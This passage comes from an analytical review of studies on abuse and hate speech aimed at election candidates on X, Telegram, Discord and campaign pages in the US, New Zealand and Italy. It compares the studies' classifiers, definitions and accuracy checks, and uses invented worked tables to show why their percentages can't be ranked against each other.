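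Cao and colleagues compared the models' issue and ideology labels with human labels, and the F1 scores were 0.81 and 0.80, respectively. They report no such comparison for toxicity, the subject of the paper.

In *Hated More*, Thakur and Finkel studied abuse of candidates. They collected 809,296 tweets from May 20 to August 23, 2024 that mentioned any of 1,031 candidates for Congress, and another 55,330 that mentioned Kamala Harris. They used classifiers to detect offensive speech about the candidate, such as insults, ridicule and threats, and hate speech, which they define as offensive speech that refers to the candidate's identity.

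| Tweets mentioning | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| All congressional candidates | 16% | under 1% |
| African-American women | 20.9% | 3.97% |
| Asian-American women | 22.6% | 1.05% |
| Latina women | 16.1% | 0.86% |
| Kamala Harris | 11.4% | 0.31% |

African-American women received the highest share of hate speech, more than three times that of white women and 18 times that of white men. *Intersectional hatred* (Finkel, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the same data, reports the same two ratios. Asian-American women received slightly more offensive tweets than African-American women but far fewer hateful ones, a difference that a single measure of toxicity would have missed.

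The brief gives no accuracy figures. This matters because people probably mention race and sex more often when they write about a Black woman than about a white man, and classifiers often mistake such mentions for hate. The gap is so large that error is unlikely to explain all of it, but precision for each group would show how much it explains. A few prominent candidates may also have received most of the tweets in their group. Resampling whole candidates, as a study of chat can resample authors, would show whether the result depends on those few candidates.

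Thakur and Finkel suggest that the low figure for Harris may partly reflect excitement about her entry into the race. Additional friendly tweets lower the hateful share even if the number of hateful ones stays the same. The figure is also compatible with the rise in sexism on Discord, because Buzelin and colleagues counted attacks on any women as a share of all messages on any subject.

### Filters and threat monitoring

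In New Zealand, the company Areto Labs sells candidates a filter that hides abusive comments on their social media pages. News Wire's *One in three comments to NZ election candidates was abusive* (2026), an article written by AI, reports the company's figures for that year's campaign. Between August 1 and November 6, the filter hid 46,941 of 144,475 comments on 34 accounts, or 32%.

Each candidate set how strict the filter was, so the 32% partly measures the candidates' tolerance. If one candidate hides every rude comment and another hides only threats, the first will appear to get far more abuse even if both receive identical comments. The candidates also chose to sign up, and 25 of the 34 accounts belonged to women or gender-diverse people. Mace (2026), in *Social media moderation tool mutes trolls, gives brands controls*, had reported in April that the company was offering its product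 free to women holding or running for office.

The company's categories are more useful because the filter assigned them at its broadest setting, regardless of what the candidate chose to hide. It classed 5.1% of comments to women as extreme, compared with 2.4% of those to men. However, the comparison includes only nine men's accounts, no check of the filter has been published, and its seller stands to gain from high figures.

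Areto Labs had also monitored the 2020 election, with a bot that responded to toxic tweets to women candidates by posting something positive. According to Scoop's *ParityBOT_NZ Processed Nearly 200,000 Tweets To Find And Fight Online Abuse*, it classed nearly 4,000 of almost 200,000 tweets as toxic, or about 2%. Abuse may have grown in the six years since, but the sixteenfold difference between this figure and the later one doesn't show that it did, because they measure different things. The 2020 figure is the share of tweets to women candidates that the bot classed as toxic, and the later one is the share of comments on candidates' own pages that the candidates preferred not to see.

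Some news reports overstated the 2020 result by a factor of 50. Indian Weekender's *NZ Elections* put the number of abusive tweets at more than 200,000, which is roughly the total number of tweets the bot processed. The Spinoff's *Social media is a hellscape for public-facing women* repeated the mistake in 2026.

Before the US midterms of November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), a nonprofit, looked for threats in replies to posts on X by ten candidates in close races. Christopher reports in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* that the CCDH found hundreds of calls for violence and a fivefold rise in threats and wishes of harm. He doesn't give the total number of replies, so some of the rise may reflect more replies as the election approached.

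### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The table sets the studies side by side. Where it gives no accuracy check, the named source reports none.

| Source | What they counted | Classifier | Accuracy check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvisi and colleagues | Messages in public Italian Telegram chats, 2023 | Perspective, threshold 0.7 | None | 0.73% toxic in the average chat |
| Pernsteiner and Rabitsch | Posts and comments in 27 Austrian Telegram channels, 2024 | Their own fine-tuned encoders | Test scores, weaker for hate and extremism | Toxicity scored above hate speech |
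| Cao and colleagues | Original posts on X about the 2024 US election | OpenAI's moderation service | For issue and ideology only | 15.2% toxic, 1.8% hate |
| Thakur and Finkel | Tweets mentioning congressional candidates, 2024 | Fine-tuned encoders | None | 16% offensive, under 1% hateful |
| Scoop | Tweets to women candidates, New Zealand, 2020 | Areto Labs' bot | None | About 2% toxic |
| News Wire | Comments on 34 campaign accounts, New Zealand, 2026 | Areto Labs' filter, with candidates' own settings | None | 32% hidden |
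| Christopher, on CCDH | Replies to ten US candidates on X, 2026 | Not given | None | Fivefold rise in threats |

It is tempting to read the last column as a ranking, with New Zealand at the top and Italy at the bottom. An invented set of 10,000 comments on candidates' posts shows how much depends on the definition:

| Kind of comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Attacks on the candidate's race, sex or religion | 80 |
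| Other insults and threats | 1,520 |
| Sneers and rude remarks that a cautious candidate would hide | 1,600 |
| Everything else | 6,800 |

For the same set of comments, a study of hate speech would report 0.8%, a study of offensive speech would report 16%, and a filter on a strict setting would flag 32%. These percentages are close to the American and New Zealand figures, so candidates in the two countries may have read equally hostile comments.

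The thresholds differ too. Alvisi and colleagues used 0.7, Cao and colleagues accepted the moderation service's own flags, and the New Zealand candidates each chose their own setting.

The Italian result depends on whether the toxic share is calculated across all messages or averaged across chats. Perspective scored 164 million messages and rated about 2.3 million of them (1.4%) toxic. The 0.73% in the table is the average of the chats' percentages, so a chat with 50 messages counts as much as one with 500,000. It is lower because larger chats evidently had a higher share of toxic messages. Neither figure is comparable with Cao and colleagues' 15.2%, because they started from a collection built with political search terms, while the Italian chats also covered football, prayer and cryptocurrency.

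Similar percentages don't confirm each other either. Cao and colleagues' 15.2% and Thakur and Finkel's 16% both describe X in 2024, but the first includes descriptions of violence and excludes replies, while the second covers only offensive speech about a candidate. The two figures could easily have differed by a factor of three without either being wrong.

### Hate by a camp and hate aimed at it

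The Discord study measured what members of each camp wrote. Thakur and Finkel measured what candidates received. News reports often treat these as the same thing, but one says little about the other. Suppose people label 650 hateful posts and record both the writer's camp and the camp of the candidate under attack:

| Written by | Against camp A's candidates | Against camp B's candidates | Total written |
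|---|---|---|---|
| Members of camp A | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Members of camp B | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Others | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Total received | 400 | 250 | 650 |

Camp A's members wrote more hate than camp B's, and camp A's candidates also received more. Camp A would therefore look like the aggressor in a study of authors and the victim in a study of candidates, and both descriptions would be true.

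The people in the "Others" row may not be voters. In New Zealand in 2020, the bot counted 1,032 toxic tweets on election night, more than a quarter of its total for the campaign. Many were replies from abroad to tweets in which Justin Trudeau, Boris Johnson and Narendra Modi congratulated Jacinda Ardern. Members of a candidate's own party can be hostile too, for instance when they think she has betrayed its principles.

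None of the studies in the earlier table fills every cell of such a grid. Cao and colleagues identify which way a post leans, but not whether it attacks a politician, a private person or a whole group. Thakur and Finkel identify the candidate but not the writer's politics, so their results can't show that Republicans wrote the hate that Democratic candidates received, though that may be plausible.

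Their results by party also depend on which women are compared. Among women of colour, hate speech made up 2.5% of tweets about Democrats and 0.1% of tweets about Republicans. Among women of all races, it made up 1.4% of tweets about Democrats and 2.2% of tweets about Republicans.

The pattern is different again for threats. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD, 2026), a research organization, reports that violent online threats against Democratic officials rose by 124% between 2021 and 2025, and threats against Republicans by 364%. Republicans, and Donald Trump in particular, received 33% more threats in its data. These figures are compatible with Thakur and Finkel's findings, because a threat need not mention race or sex, and "we should replace her with a man" is not a threat. The change of president may explain much of the difference between the parties, since presidents attract threats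 whatever their party, and a Democrat was in the White House for most of 2021 and a Republican for most of 2025. Comparing each party's officials in and out of power would separate the effect of party from the effect of holding the presidency.

### Where the findings agree and conflict

Identity-based hate was a small part of the hostility in every study that measured both. It accounted for 1.8 of the 15.2 percentage points of hostility in Cao and colleagues' data, and for less than 1 of the 16 points in Thakur and Finkel's. In New Zealand, 80% of the filter's flags were for personal attacks. The studies used different classifiers and definitions, so their agreement is fairly convincing.

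Women candidates received more abuse than men in both the United States and New Zealand. In the United States, 18% of tweets about women candidates were offensive, compared with 15% of those about men. In both countries, the gap was wider for the worst abuse.

Cao and colleagues also measured somewhat more hostility on the American right than on the left in 2024, as the Discord study did. The two results don't yet confirm each other independently, because neither team reports checking its hostility labels by hand and both classifiers may label heated talk about immigration as abuse. If both make that error, their results will agree whether or not the right was more hostile.

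The studies disagree about whether racism or sexism is more common. In New Zealand, Areto Labs' filter detected racism 2,920 times and sexism 1,238 times, although most of the accounts belonged to women. This surprised the company, which usually finds more sexism in such samples, according to News Wire. In Thakur and Finkel's study of Democratic women of colour in the United States, gender-based hate (1.2% of tweets) was more common than race-based hate (0.5%). Sexism also reached the highest share of any class on Discord. The results may differ partly because comments on a candidate's page can attack other people. The New Zealand count would include a racist remark about immigrants under a post on housing, whereas Thakur and Finkel looked for hate about the candidate.

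It is also unclear whether elections are followed by a lasting rise in hate. The largest test, *Trumping Hate on Twitter?* (Siegel, Nikitin and colleagues, 2021), analysed more than 750 million tweets about the 2016 US election and almost 400 million from a random sample of American users. Hateful language rose briefly after some campaign events, but the study found no persistent increase during the campaign or in the six months after Trump's victory. A study comparing only the week before an event with the week after could have reported a surge.

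More recent monitoring, of threats rather than hate speech, suggests a long-term rise. In *Tick tock traitor*, Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak (2026) found that violent rhetoric against leading US officials more than tripled between 2021 and 2025, with a median increase of 5% a month. The rise must have been uneven, because a steady 5% a month would multiply the total by more than ten in four years. The number must have dropped sharply in some months, so the size of the rise depends on which months are compared.

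Christopher reports a CCDH analysis in which threats and hate against US politicians on Facebook quadrupled after Meta ended its fact-checking programme in January 2025. A Meta spokesperson responded that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. These statements could both be true. Posts aimed at politicians are a tiny part of all posts on Facebook, so abuse of politicians can multiply without noticeably changing the overall rate. Meta also counts only content that breaks its rules, and it relaxed those rules in the same year. Some kinds of posts that counted as hateful conduct in 2024 might not have counted in 2025, which would keep the official figure down even if people posted more of them.
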